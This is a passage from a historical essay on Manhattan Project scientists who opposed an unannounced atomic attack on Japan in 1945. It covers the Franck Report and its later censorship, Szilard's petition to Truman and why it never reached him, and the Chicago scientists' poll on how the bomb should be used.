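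Officials above Bard were already discussing parts of his plan. The minutes of the Committee of Three (1945), where the secretaries of War, the Navy and State met regularly, show that Stimson read out a draft on a warning to Japan the day before Bard wrote. Stimson and his colleagues generally agreed on its tone. They found a public call to surrender easier to accept than advance notice of the bomb, which Stimson's own committee had twice advised against.

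Harrison sent Bard's memorandum to Stimson on 28 June. Historians disagree about whether Bard also put his case to Truman in person. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman told Bard he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly. According to Burr, Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support the denial. The logs and the denial are the better evidence, so Truman probably never heard the argument from Bard himself.

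## What did the Franck Report argue, and what became of it?

The Franck Report, a memorandum by seven scientists at the Met Lab, argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The scientists finished it on 11 June 1945, five days after Stimson told Truman that the Interim Committee recommended such an attack. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to its allies in an uninhabited place first, mainly because they believed a surprise attack would damage the chances of controlling nuclear weapons after the war.

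### Why the dissent came from Chicago

By 1945 the Met Lab in Chicago had done most of its work on reactors and plutonium, and the project's focus had moved to other sites. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, argues in his Arms Control Wonk article *The Franck Report* (2011) that the Chicago scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge.

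The laboratory's staffing fits this. In May 1944 the chemist Glenn Seaborg counted 92 men in his section, 31 of them working on processes for Hanford, according to *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (Seaborg, 1992), a diary he later reconstructed from laboratory records. He learned the same week that Hanford expected to start its first reactor in September and to have plutonium by December. So about a third of his section was developing processes that others would soon be running. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the first half of 1945 was the busiest time of the war.

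The Chicago scientists' spare time helps explain when they spoke up, but it explains less about what they said. They had started thinking about the post-war world in 1944, when Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, chaired a committee on the future of "nucleonics", their word for nuclear science and industry. Its members included Franck and Fermi. The Jeffries report, finished that November, was mostly about research and industry, but it also warned of an arms race and called for international control. Franck's group also started from research. They wrote that they could not plan post-war research without discussing politics, and this led them to the question of using the bomb against Japan.

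James Franck, a refugee from Germany who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, was one of the heads of the chemistry division. The other members were Seaborg, Szilard, the physicists Donald Hughes and J. C. Stearns (probably the Stearns who had surveyed the target cities), James Nickson from the health staff, and Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist. Rabinowitch wrote most of the text, but later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

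They had little more than a week, because Compton had briefed the staff only on 2 June. Others also worried about who would speak for them, and on 6 June fifteen project scientists asked for a chemist on the Scientific Panel. They proposed Harold Urey of Columbia University, but the panel still consisted of four physicists.

It is unclear how much Compton told Franck's group. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he reported the Interim Committee's conclusion that the United States should use the bomb without warning. If so, it is strange that the group described a surprise attack only as "one possible way" of revealing the weapon, and offered the committee suggestions as though it had not yet decided. They probably did not know that they were arguing against a recommendation already on its way to the President.

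### The argument

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) first considered how the United States might protect itself without an international agreement. One option was to keep its discoveries secret, but they thought this could protect the country for a few years at most. The basic science was common knowledge, the British knew almost as much as the Americans, and Soviet physicists had understood the implications by 1940. In peacetime, the project's scientists would also scatter to universities and continue related research.

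The Franck Report also doubted that buying up the world's uranium would work. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large reserves of its own.

The United States could also try to build more and better bombs than anyone else. Franck's group expected it to succeed, but did not think this would make the country safe. A rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them all off at once. Such an attack could kill tens of millions of people, and retaliation would not undo that. Without an agreement, the only defence the group could think of was to move people and factories out of the big cities and spread them across the country, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

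The Franck Report called for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. It argued that every great power, including the Soviet Union, would have reason to want one, and that mistrust was the only obstacle. How the world first learned about the bomb therefore mattered a great deal.

The Franck Report argued that even if international control was achievable, a surprise attack might ruin it. Other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon, suddenly used it, and then proposed to abolish it.

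The Franck Report argued that if international control was out of reach, there would be an arms race, and the United States should want it to start as late as possible. The first bombs had taken about three years and enormous plants to produce. The project was about to learn how to turn ordinary uranium and thorium into bomb material, which could provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the report argued, it was better to leave other countries unsure whether a bomb would work at all.

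A surprise attack was therefore a mistake whether or not one trusted the Russians. This is the cleverest part of the report, but most people remember only the proposal for a demonstration. The case for a demonstration was weaker because it depended on a real chance of international control of atomic weapons. Without that chance, a demonstration would also start an arms race.

| | Surprise attack on Japan | Early demonstration | Keeping the bomb hidden |
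| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If control is achievable | Destroys the trust an agreement needs | Gives the best opening for an agreement | May make other countries suspicious |
| If control is out of reach | Starts the arms race at once | Also starts the arms race at once | Delays the race while the American lead grows |

The Franck Report also raised doubts about keeping the bomb secret. It warned that the American lead would stop growing if the public would not pay for more work on a weapon it had never heard of, and that rivals would start their own work anyway if enough information leaked.

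### The forecasts

The group predicted that in ten years a bomb might contain 20 kg of material, of which 6%, or 1.2 kg, would split before the bomb blew itself apart. Since splitting a kilogram releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, the explosion would equal some 20,000 tons. One such bomb could destroy about 3 square miles of a city, and larger ones, still weighing less than a ton, could destroy more than ten.

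The forecast of 20,000 tons came true in two months. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons, and the Nagasaki bomb with 21,000, from about 6 kg of plutonium. In April 1945 Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had already estimated 5,000 to 20,000 tons per bomb "now" and perhaps 100,000 eventually. Compartmentalisation probably kept that estimate from Franck's group in Chicago. But the planners at Los Alamos had been even more cautious about the plutonium bomb in May, so Franck's group was not alone in underestimating it. All these estimates were far below the 15 million tons of the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in March 1954.

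Franck's group did better at predicting how quickly rivals would catch up. The Franck Report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the existing American lead, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. The forecast was partly lucky, because the group had not allowed for Soviet spies supplying the design of the Nagasaki bomb. It was also close to the Interim Committee's estimate of three to ten years. The Chicago scientists and the officials disagreed much more about what to do with the lead than about how long it would last.

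Ten years after the report, the Soviet Union had not matched the American nuclear arsenal in size. In 1955 it had about 200 nuclear weapons, and the United States had about 2,400. But that November the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of modern design, only three years after the first American hydrogen bomb test.

The Franck Report's figures on surviving an attack were rougher. Franck's group calculated that an enemy with ten tons of bomb material could destroy at least 500 square miles, and wanted American industry so spread out that no area that size would be worth attacking. But by their own figures, ten tons would make nearly 500 bombs and destroy well over 1,000 square miles. They also gave the area of the United States as about six million square miles, which is far too large. Both errors made dispersal look easier than it was, but neither affects the argument about Japan.

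### The demonstration, and when the bomb could still be used

The group proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, which in June 1945 still usually meant the countries allied against Germany and Japan. America could then tell the world that it had such a weapon but had not used it, and that it was ready to give the weapon up and join other countries in supervising it.

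von Hippel and Yoshida (2017), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the bomb’s power*, point out that the audience was therefore the allies, and the purpose was arms control. The Scientific Panel, which reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, was answering a different question. Franck's group had not promised that a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

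Von Hippel and Yoshida consider what a demonstration near Tokyo might have achieved. A night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay could have left the land undamaged, but the light would have peaked after about a second and a half and mostly faded within eight seconds. Few officials would have been looking, and there would have been nothing to inspect afterwards. An explosion over a mountain forest within 50 kilometres of the city would have left burned and flattened trees across an area about 3 kilometres wide. They think this could have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities, though that is only a guess.

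Franck's group wrote that, after a demonstration, the United States could still use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or at least evacuate the target area. Other countries would then share the responsibility.

Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, emphasizes these conditions. He argues that historians have wrongly treated the report as a rejection of any use in combat, and he names three later collections that reprinted it without the conditional passages. He is right about the text, but he understates the dissent when he says the dissenters only modestly questioned the decision. Meeting the conditions would have meant revealing the bomb's existence, gathering foreign observers and winning the approval of dozens of governments, all before an attack planned for August,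 so in practice the group was asking the government not to bomb Japan that summer.

Kirstein also calls their arguments tactical rather than ethical. This is mostly fair, since they said their case for delay held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". But they did describe the bomb as a way of destroying civilian life wholesale, and compared it with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled and not used. Perhaps they emphasized national security over morality because they thought officials would listen to it more readily.

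One objection the Franck Report anticipated was that scientists had started the project themselves, so their reluctance to use the bomb was odd. It answered that they had hurried because they feared Germany would build a bomb and use it without scruple. Germany had surrendered in May 1945, a month before the report.

The other was that Congress and taxpayers would want a return on their money. The group replied that Americans already accepted having poison gas that they did not use, and so would understand keeping a weapon for an extreme emergency. The plants could also serve peaceful purposes, including producing power. But this conflicted with the simplest method of international control they suggested, which was to ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make bombs. They admitted that this would rule out nuclear power as well. To keep the power stations, countries would have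 to accept an arrangement that required much more trust, in which inspectors tracked every pound of uranium from the mine onwards. The group also passed on a suggestion to dilute the purified material so that it would take two or three years to make it usable in weapons again.

### Where the reasoning is weak

The Franck Report's biggest gap is its treatment of the war itself. Franck's group compared the options by their effect on a future arms race, and by that measure an attack always looked bad. They acknowledged that an attack might save American lives, but said that the damage to international trust might outweigh this. They did not estimate how many people would die if the war went on, or mention the Asian civilians living under Japanese occupation. Someone who expected the bomb to end the war months earlier could accept their whole argument about the arms race and still favour an attack.

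The Franck Report questioned whether the first bombs were powerful enough to break Japan's will, particularly as ordinary bombing had already burned its largest cities. This doubt was reasonable given what the scientists knew. But it also counts against the demonstration the report proposed, because if destroying a city would not impress Japan, an explosion in a desert might not impress anyone else much.

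The report's offer to the world was also inconsistent. America would try to gain trust by saying that it had not used the bomb and would renounce it, while keeping the option of using it on Japan a few weeks later. Requiring United Nations approval for that use reduced the inconsistency, but it would have given the Soviet Union a say in an American military decision. American officials would not have agreed to this, since they would soon try to cancel Britain's existing right of consent.

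The group was probably too hopeful in thinking that only mistrust prevented an agreement with the Soviet Union. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that holding back the bomb and offering international control would have stopped the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia. In the pessimistic half of its argument, the group assumed that the United States could leave its rivals guessing, but Soviet intelligence already had sources inside Los Alamos. But Stalin gave his bomb programme its highest priority only after Hiroshima, so the attack does seem to have sped up the race, as the group had predicted. A public demonstration might well have had the same effect.

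The Franck Report was also wrong about American opinion, at least at first. It said an informed public was far from certain to support using the bomb, but 85% of Americans approved in a Gallup poll in August 1945. The poll is not quite a fair test, because respondents did not yet know much about what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Compton had another objection, which is harder to answer. He thought that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would not have adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Von Hippel and Yoshida likewise suspect that restraint in 1945 might not have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. Nobody has used one in war since. It is uncomfortable to count the taboo in favour of destroying two cities, and the argument cannot be tested, but Franck's group did not consider it.

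### Who read it

Franck took the report to Washington himself on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the Secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton, who disagreed with the report but was helping to deliver it, added a covering letter. He urged Stimson to study the report, according to Burr, but complained that it did not consider the lives that using the bomb would probably save. Kirstein notes that Compton did not mention the conditions under which the report would have accepted an attack.

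Compton certainly knew the report well, and the rest of the panel at least knew of the demonstration proposal. On 26 June Harrison, Stimson's assistant, summarised the scientists' case for Stimson, saying they opposed using the bomb on any enemy country "at this time". Kirstein calls this inaccurate. The summary left out the scientists' conditions, but it was roughly right about what Franck's group wanted that June. The greater problem was that it came five days after the Interim Committee had confirmed its recommendation.

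It is uncertain whether Stimson read the report itself. The panel received the question in his name, but Harrison could have arranged this. There is no good evidence that Truman saw the report. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that the Chicago scientists were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", because they could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody but never got any reaction.

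Stimson had already heard much of the argument from people closer to him. In September 1944 Bush and Conant had warned him about the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race, the possibility of hydrogen bombs and the need for international inspection. Burr also cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who argues that Franck's group and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Russians. The scientists thought the shock would make agreement harder, while the officials hoped it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Listening more closely to Franck might not have settled that disagreement.

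The proposal that got furthest was to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Harrison reported that many of the scientists wanted this whether or not they agreed with Franck, and the Interim Committee had already come to favor it. The other proposals failed, which encouraged Szilard to try petitioning the President in July.

### What the censor removed

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. By then he was editing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Chicago scientists had started after the war, and his colleagues were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy. The officer who passed on the request noted that most of the information was already public. He assumed the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell.

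The Army agreed but required eight changes, which *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces through the archives. Some had a technical purpose. The censor removed references to thorium, probably because Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. He also changed "million" to "thousand" in the scientists' claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a German rocket, perhaps because the larger number hinted at the hydrogen bomb. The correct figure for the bombs of 1945 was between the two.

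Other changes protected no technical secret. The censor cut a sentence about the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the bomb, and another saying that a surprise attack might destroy the chance of international agreement. He also removed the closing appeal to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range national policy rather than military expediency. The scientists had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor changed the quoted words to "considerations, merely, of military tactics". Wellerstein suspects the motives were mostly political, as Congress was then debating who should control atomic energy and officials were drafting a plan for international control. Six months after the war, physicists who had once decided for themselves what to publish needed the Army's permission to print their political opinions.

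The *Bulletin* published the censored text on 1 May 1946. One sentence, which someone had typed over with x's and then inked out, stayed hidden until Wellerstein found an original copy in the National Archives in 2014 and deciphered it. After explaining that fear of Germany had driven them to build the bomb, the scientists had written that an early, unannounced attack might lead other nations to regard the United States as "a nascent Germany". Wellerstein is sure of every word except "nascent".

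## What did the Szilard petition ask, and why did it not reach Truman?

In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Met Lab petitioned Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had first published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition reached Stimson's office five days before the attack on Hiroshima, but an assistant filed it there and it went no further.

### The meeting with Byrnes

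Szilard had first tried to see the President. In March 1945 he wrote a long memorandum arguing that the United States needed international control because it would be vulnerable to atomic attack, and he persuaded Einstein to write him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before they could meet. When Szilard then asked to see Truman, an aide sent him to Byrnes instead, according to OSTI.

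Szilard and Byrnes met on 28 May at Byrnes's home in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard brought Harold Urey of Columbia and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Met Lab. Byrnes, who represented Truman on the Interim Committee, thought the bomb would make Russia "more manageable" after the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Szilard thought it would start an arms race. The museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman. Byrnes later wrote in his memoirs that Szilard wanted scientists to discuss the matter with the Cabinet, and that this desire to take part in policy-making had made a bad impression on him.

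Szilard got a hearing from Byrnes, who had real influence and three days later attended the Interim Committee's main discussion of the bomb. Szilard's approach failed because Byrnes disagreed with him and did not think a physicist should have a part in the decision.

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that unless someone used atomic weapons in the war, the public would not understand how destructive they were and would not accept the sacrifices that peace required. Compton made much the same argument against the Franck Report a year and a half later. By then Germany had surrendered, which removed Szilard's original reason for wanting the bomb.

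The Franck Report went to Washington in June and got no answer. Around then the Army stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and Szilard took this to mean a test was close. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* (Gest, 2001) quotes his recollection that he no longer believed anyone could dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities. He wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. Howard Gest, a young chemist at Oak Ridge in 1945, had signed the petition and later searched the National Archives to find out what had happened to it.

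### From the first draft to the last

The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 3 July, the day Byrnes became Secretary of State. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it. Szilard then rewrote it to win more support, and the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico.

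| Subject | Draft of 3 July | Version of 17 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What might be effective | "the destruction of Japanese cities by means of atomic bombs" | "attacks by atomic bombs" |
| When an attack is unjustified | In the present circumstances, at least until Japan has heard the terms and had a chance to surrender | Until Japan has heard the terms "in detail" and had a chance to surrender |
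| If Japan still refuses | America might have to re-examine its position on using the bomb | America might "in certain circumstances" have to use the bomb, but only after considering its moral responsibilities |
| American air raids so far | The same methods Americans had condemned when Germany bombed English cities | Not mentioned |
| Precedent | The first nation to use the bomb may open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale" | The same words |
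| After the war | Not mentioned | If rival powers have uncontrolled bombs, all cities will be in constant danger; America's lead brings an "obligation of restraint" |
| Request to Truman | No atomic bombs in the present phase of the war | No atomic bombs in this war unless Japan has refused published terms; after that, Truman to decide in the light of the moral responsibilities |

The draft was inconsistent, because Szilard allowed for an exception in the body but not in the request at the end. If Truman had granted that request, he would have given up the bomb for an undefined "phase" of the war. In the final version, Szilard moved the exception into the request and extended the request to the whole war. Even the July draft was not a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs, although the museum describes his original proposal that way.

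He also cut two paragraphs on ruthlessness that called atomic bombs primarily a means of annihilating cities and compared American air raids with German ones. These were probably the hardest passages to sign in wartime. He replaced them with the Franck Report's concern about rival powers and America's moral standing after the war. Szilard had told colleagues that the draft rested on "purely moral considerations", but the final version argued partly from national security.

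Neither version asked for a demonstration or for any warning about the bomb. Truman could have met the first condition by publishing detailed surrender terms without mentioning atomic weapons. On 26 July the Allies published terms from Potsdam, including a promise that Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives. Japan's prime minister dismissed the terms two days later. Truman had come fairly close to meeting the first condition without having seen it, although the signers could have objected that terms which left out the Emperor's future were not detailed enough.

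### Who signed

The final petition had 70 names, only 11 more than the draft, but the receipt kept with Szilard's own copy, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), describes a petition from 67 scientists, and the editors of his recollections counted 68.

Szilard's best-known co-signer was Wigner. Bartky and Austin Brues, the director of the biology division, also signed. About 20 of the 70 signers were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants, and at least two were soldiers whom the Army had assigned to the laboratory. Of the seven men who had signed the Franck Report a month earlier, only Szilard and Nickson signed the petition. Franck did not, although Edward Teller had the impression that Franck agreed with Szilard. Perhaps Franck was discouraged by what had happened to other documents sent to Washington, or perhaps he disliked petitions.

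Wigner carried a copy to Oak Ridge, where scientists at the Clinton Laboratories wrote their own petitions. One, dated 13 July, had 18 signatures. Another had 67, and its signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction", so that Japan could consider what refusing to surrender would mean. They also wanted it demonstrated to the peoples of the world, whatever happened in the war. This petition was closer to the Franck Report than to Szilard's petition, though Gest, who signed it, thought that all the petitions carried essentially the same message.

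In an earlier book, the journalist Peter Wyden counted 88 signers at Oak Ridge, and Gest corrected this to 67. But the two Oak Ridge petitions together had 85 names, so Wyden may have been counting both. Including the 70 signers at Chicago, about 155 people signed. This was a small share of the project's scientists, but many of the others did not know they were building a bomb and so could not have objected to its use.

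More people might have signed if the Army had not stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, on the grounds that it revealed a bomb was nearly ready. According to Wyden, a colonel "bawled out" Wigner. The security argument had some merit, since the petition told readers that the Army had atomic bombs, but the same argument would have ruled out any petition by scientists about the bomb.

The scientists who opposed an unannounced attack were organised and articulate, but some of their colleagues wanted the government to use the bomb. In one counter-petition, which Compton later printed in his memoirs, the signers argued that the men fighting in the Pacific were entitled to the weapons designed for them, and that saving even a handful of American lives would justify using the bomb.

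### Los Alamos

On 4 July Szilard sent the draft to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his letter to them, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the petition might have only a small chance of influencing events, but he wanted a large number of scientists to be clearly on record. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Germany's acts during the war, even though those Germans would have risked their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people running the project.

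Szilard also argued that scientists in particular should speak because other Americans did not know there was a choice to make. The people who had worked on atomic power were a sample of the population, he said, and the only one able to form an opinion.

Teller, by then at Los Alamos, decided to do nothing and gave his reasons in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945). The surviving text bears the same date as Szilard's letter, so either the date is wrong or Teller was answering an earlier conversation, which he mentions. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that no amount of protesting would "save our souls". He did not believe that anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, which required people to learn what the next one would be like, so "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

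He argued mainly that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" did not entitle the scientists to a voice in how it was used. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists could help only by pressing for an end to secrecy.

Teller's principle is attractive, but it could not be put into practice in July 1945. He expected the secrecy to end "as soon as the military situation permits", which meant after the attack, so the people as a whole could have no part in the decision. Szilard's answer was not very democratic either, since nobody had chosen the scientists to represent the public, and a few thousand physicists and chemists are not typical of Americans. But he was right that no better-informed public existed at the time.

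Teller later gave a different account in an interview. He said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists knew too little to meddle in political pressure, and that he was ashamed of having given in. Wyden writes that Oppenheimer forbade the petition at Los Alamos, but Gest found evidence only of persuasion, not of a ban. Gest also cites Martin Sherwin, who thinks Teller may never have disagreed with Oppenheimer on this. The letter supports Sherwin, because Teller gives his reasons at length and seems to mean them, though one resembles the Scientific Panel's disclaimer of special competence, which Oppenheimer had signed less than three weeks before.

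No signatures came from Los Alamos. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she felt that the military had decided long before.

### The poll

Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to hold a secret poll to find out how many people there agreed with Szilard. Daniels took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to each staff member individually. Each person wrote down the number of their preferred option and put it in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting the patent division and the separate Argonne laboratory. Daniels reported the results to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

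| Option | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective for a quick surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender "before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
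| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. Thursday the 12th seems more likely. Boing Boing's *The Manhattan Project Poll on the Use of Atomic Weapons, July 1945* (2008) also places the poll before the 16 July test. If so, the voters did not yet know whether the plutonium bomb worked.

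Almost half chose the second option, but it is unclear what they took it to mean. A "military demonstration in Japan" could be an explosion over an empty area, watched by Japanese officers, or an attack on a real military target to show what would follow. The third option was an "experimental" demonstration, which suggests that the second meant an attack. But the voters had heard about the Franck Report throughout June, and the Franck Report used "demonstration" to mean a harmless explosion. The second option also promised a chance to surrender "before full use", which suggests something well short of destroying a city.

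People reporting the poll could therefore count the second option on either side. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, added it to the first and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added it to the third and reported that 72% favoured a demonstration first. Both sums are correct and depend on the same 69 ambiguous votes, although Gest calls the second figure correct and Nichols's account inaccurate. It is safer to conclude that only 15% wanted the government to use the bomb without any demonstration, and that only 13% ruled out using it on Japan altogether.

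Compton reported to Nichols on 24 July that the second option was the clear favourite. He added that he preferred it too and that, as far as he could tell, so did most informed groups. He had just helped to write that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", so he presumably took a military demonstration to mean an attack.

In the petition, Szilard asked Truman to publish the terms of surrender, but none of the options on Daniels's ballot mentioned terms. A voter who wanted clear terms first and an attack only if Japan refused them had no obvious option to choose.

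### Two weeks in transit

Truman sailed for Europe on 7 July, four days after Szilard's first draft. Photographs collected by the Department of Energy (2013) show Stimson arriving in Berlin on 15 July, and Truman and Byrnes there on the 16th. All three were at the Potsdam conference when Szilard finished collecting signatures.

Szilard would have preferred to send the petition directly to the White House, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels. According to the museum, Groves also insisted on them. Szilard gave the papers to Compton on 19 July, including a copy in a sealed envelope, which he asked to be opened only by the person authorised to open the President's mail. That day Stimson was in Potsdam, discussing the bomb with Lord Cherwell, according to the diary entry published by the State Department.

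Compton sent the petition and the poll to Nichols on 24 July. Nichols forwarded them to Groves on 25 July, the same day the War Department ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed.

Nichols did not try to stop the petition. In his covering letter he recommended sending the papers to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to control the "individual activities" of scientists with political ideas and keep them to proper channels. He also wrote that, contrary to what Szilard hoped, the papers taken together generally supported the existing plans for the bomb. He based this mostly on the poll, which he said was of "outstanding scientists", although Daniels had asked anyone on the academic staff. Gest reads the letter as evidence that the Army intended to mute the petition. The letter was certainly slanted,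 but if Groves had followed Nichols's advice, Truman would have received the petition along with a rebuttal.

Groves kept the papers for a week. His office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, by which time the uranium bomb was on the Pacific island of Tinian, ready for use.

The museum's account places Stimson still in Europe on that day, and Gest agrees in one passage. Elsewhere Gest writes that Stimson had returned by 30 July. This must be right, because Stimson sent Truman a message from Washington that day asking him to approve the public statement on the bombing. Truman approved it the next day, so the War Department could evidently get an urgent question about the bomb to the President in Potsdam and have an answer within about a day.

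Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded in a memorandum of May 1946 the decision that sending the papers to the White House would serve no useful purpose, particularly as the President was abroad. According to the memorandum, the proper authorities had already "fully considered and settled" the use of the bomb, and the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. Arneson does not name the person who made the decision. According to Gest, Harrison put the papers in the secret file.

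The argument about the President's absence was weak, because Stimson had just reached him quickly. The argument about the panel was not much better. The panel had told Stimson in June that its colleagues disagreed, but it took one side itself, a month before the petition. Most of the signers had no other official route. Arneson also described the petition as urging the United States not to use the bomb in the present war, which left out Szilard's condition. An official who read only this summary would have thought the signers were asking for much more than they were.

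His first argument was the real reason. The order to attack was already a week old when the petition arrived on 1 August, so the petition was asking Truman to reverse a decision. It is doubtful that he would have done so, but on 19 July, before the order was issued, there was still time to ask him.

Gest later found the envelope addressed to the President in the National Archives. Somebody had torn it open roughly. It contained a single-page copy of the petition with 12 signatures, including Szilard's and Wigner's.

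Szilard suspected early on that Truman had never received the petition. In "My Trial as a War Criminal", a satirical story he wrote after the war, the Russians occupy New York and try him for his part in Hiroshima. He offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor objects that he let it go through Groves's department and should have known better.

### Groves's case against Szilard

Groves had been gathering material on Szilard for years. In June 1943 his security officers recommended ending the surveillance. Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. By this reasoning, no amount of innocent behaviour could clear Szilard. Bernstein (1987) reports in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard once wrote on a security form that his hobby was "baiting the brass", which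 did not help his case.

On 4 July 1945, the day Szilard sent his draft to the other laboratories, Groves wrote to ask Cherwell what he had discussed with Szilard when they met in Washington in May 1943. According to the notes to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves was interested because he could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had told Cherwell anything secret. The letter's date shows that Groves was looking for grounds to prosecute Szilard while the petition was still circulating, although the museum places this search after the bombing.

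Cherwell vouched for Szilard's discretion, but his reply included an odd recollection from Oxford before the war. Szilard had suggested then that scientists agree not to help anyone use chain reactions to kill, which was far more than he asked for in his July 1945 petition.

### Keeping the petition secret

After Hiroshima, Szilard told the Manhattan District that he intended to declassify the petition and publish it. An officer telephoned to say that Groves wanted it classified as secret again. Szilard refused to do this based only on a phone call, and asked for a letter explaining why a petition that contained no secrets should be classified.

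He received three pages, also stamped "Secret". The officer wrote that he could not know what Groves was thinking, but he assumed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project during the war, which might have slowed the work. In July the petition had contained a real secret, the existence of the bomb. Once that became public on 6 August, keeping the petition classified could protect only the impression that the project's scientists had agreed with one another.

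The petition remained secret for about 12 years after the war, and Stimson's 1947 defence of the bombing does not mention it. Gest says the petition stayed classified until September 1958, but Szilard's own copy carries an Atomic Energy Commission stamp cancelling its classification on 23 July 1957. The National Archives copy of his covering letter, stamped in November 1961, refers to a Defense Department directive of 27 September 1958. Different offices seem to have released different copies at different times, and Gest's date may be that of the directive.

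### What happened to the signers

After the war, Szilard wanted to work on peaceful uses of atomic energy at the new Argonne National Laboratory, which grew out of the Met Lab. Argonne turned him down, largely because of Groves's continuing influence, according to OSTI. He moved into biology and became a professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago in 1946. Groves might well have kept him out of Argonne even without the petition, since their quarrel began long before it.

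There is less evidence about the other signers. The petition's file also contains two undated lists of their names, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946. Whoever drew them up marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important", and often noted when the person had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its signers' job titles, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists to retaliate. The lists show that somebody was keeping track of the signers more than a year after the war, and it is hard to think of a friendly reason for this, but they do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing. Many people left the laboratory in those months because the war was over.

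The museum goes further and says that few signers could continue in weapons work, because many failed to get clearance and others still had moral objections. It gives no names or numbers. Some signers clearly did well. Wigner became research director at Oak Ridge in 1946 and later sat on the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Larned Asprey, one of the soldiers, spent most of his career as a chemist at Los Alamos. Neither career proves that junior signers without Wigner's reputation were safe, and a refused clearance often leaves little trace in public records. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, received a certificate from Stimson, dated 6 August 1945, thanking him for his part in producing the bomb.

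## Who decided to use the bomb, and could the objectors have changed it?

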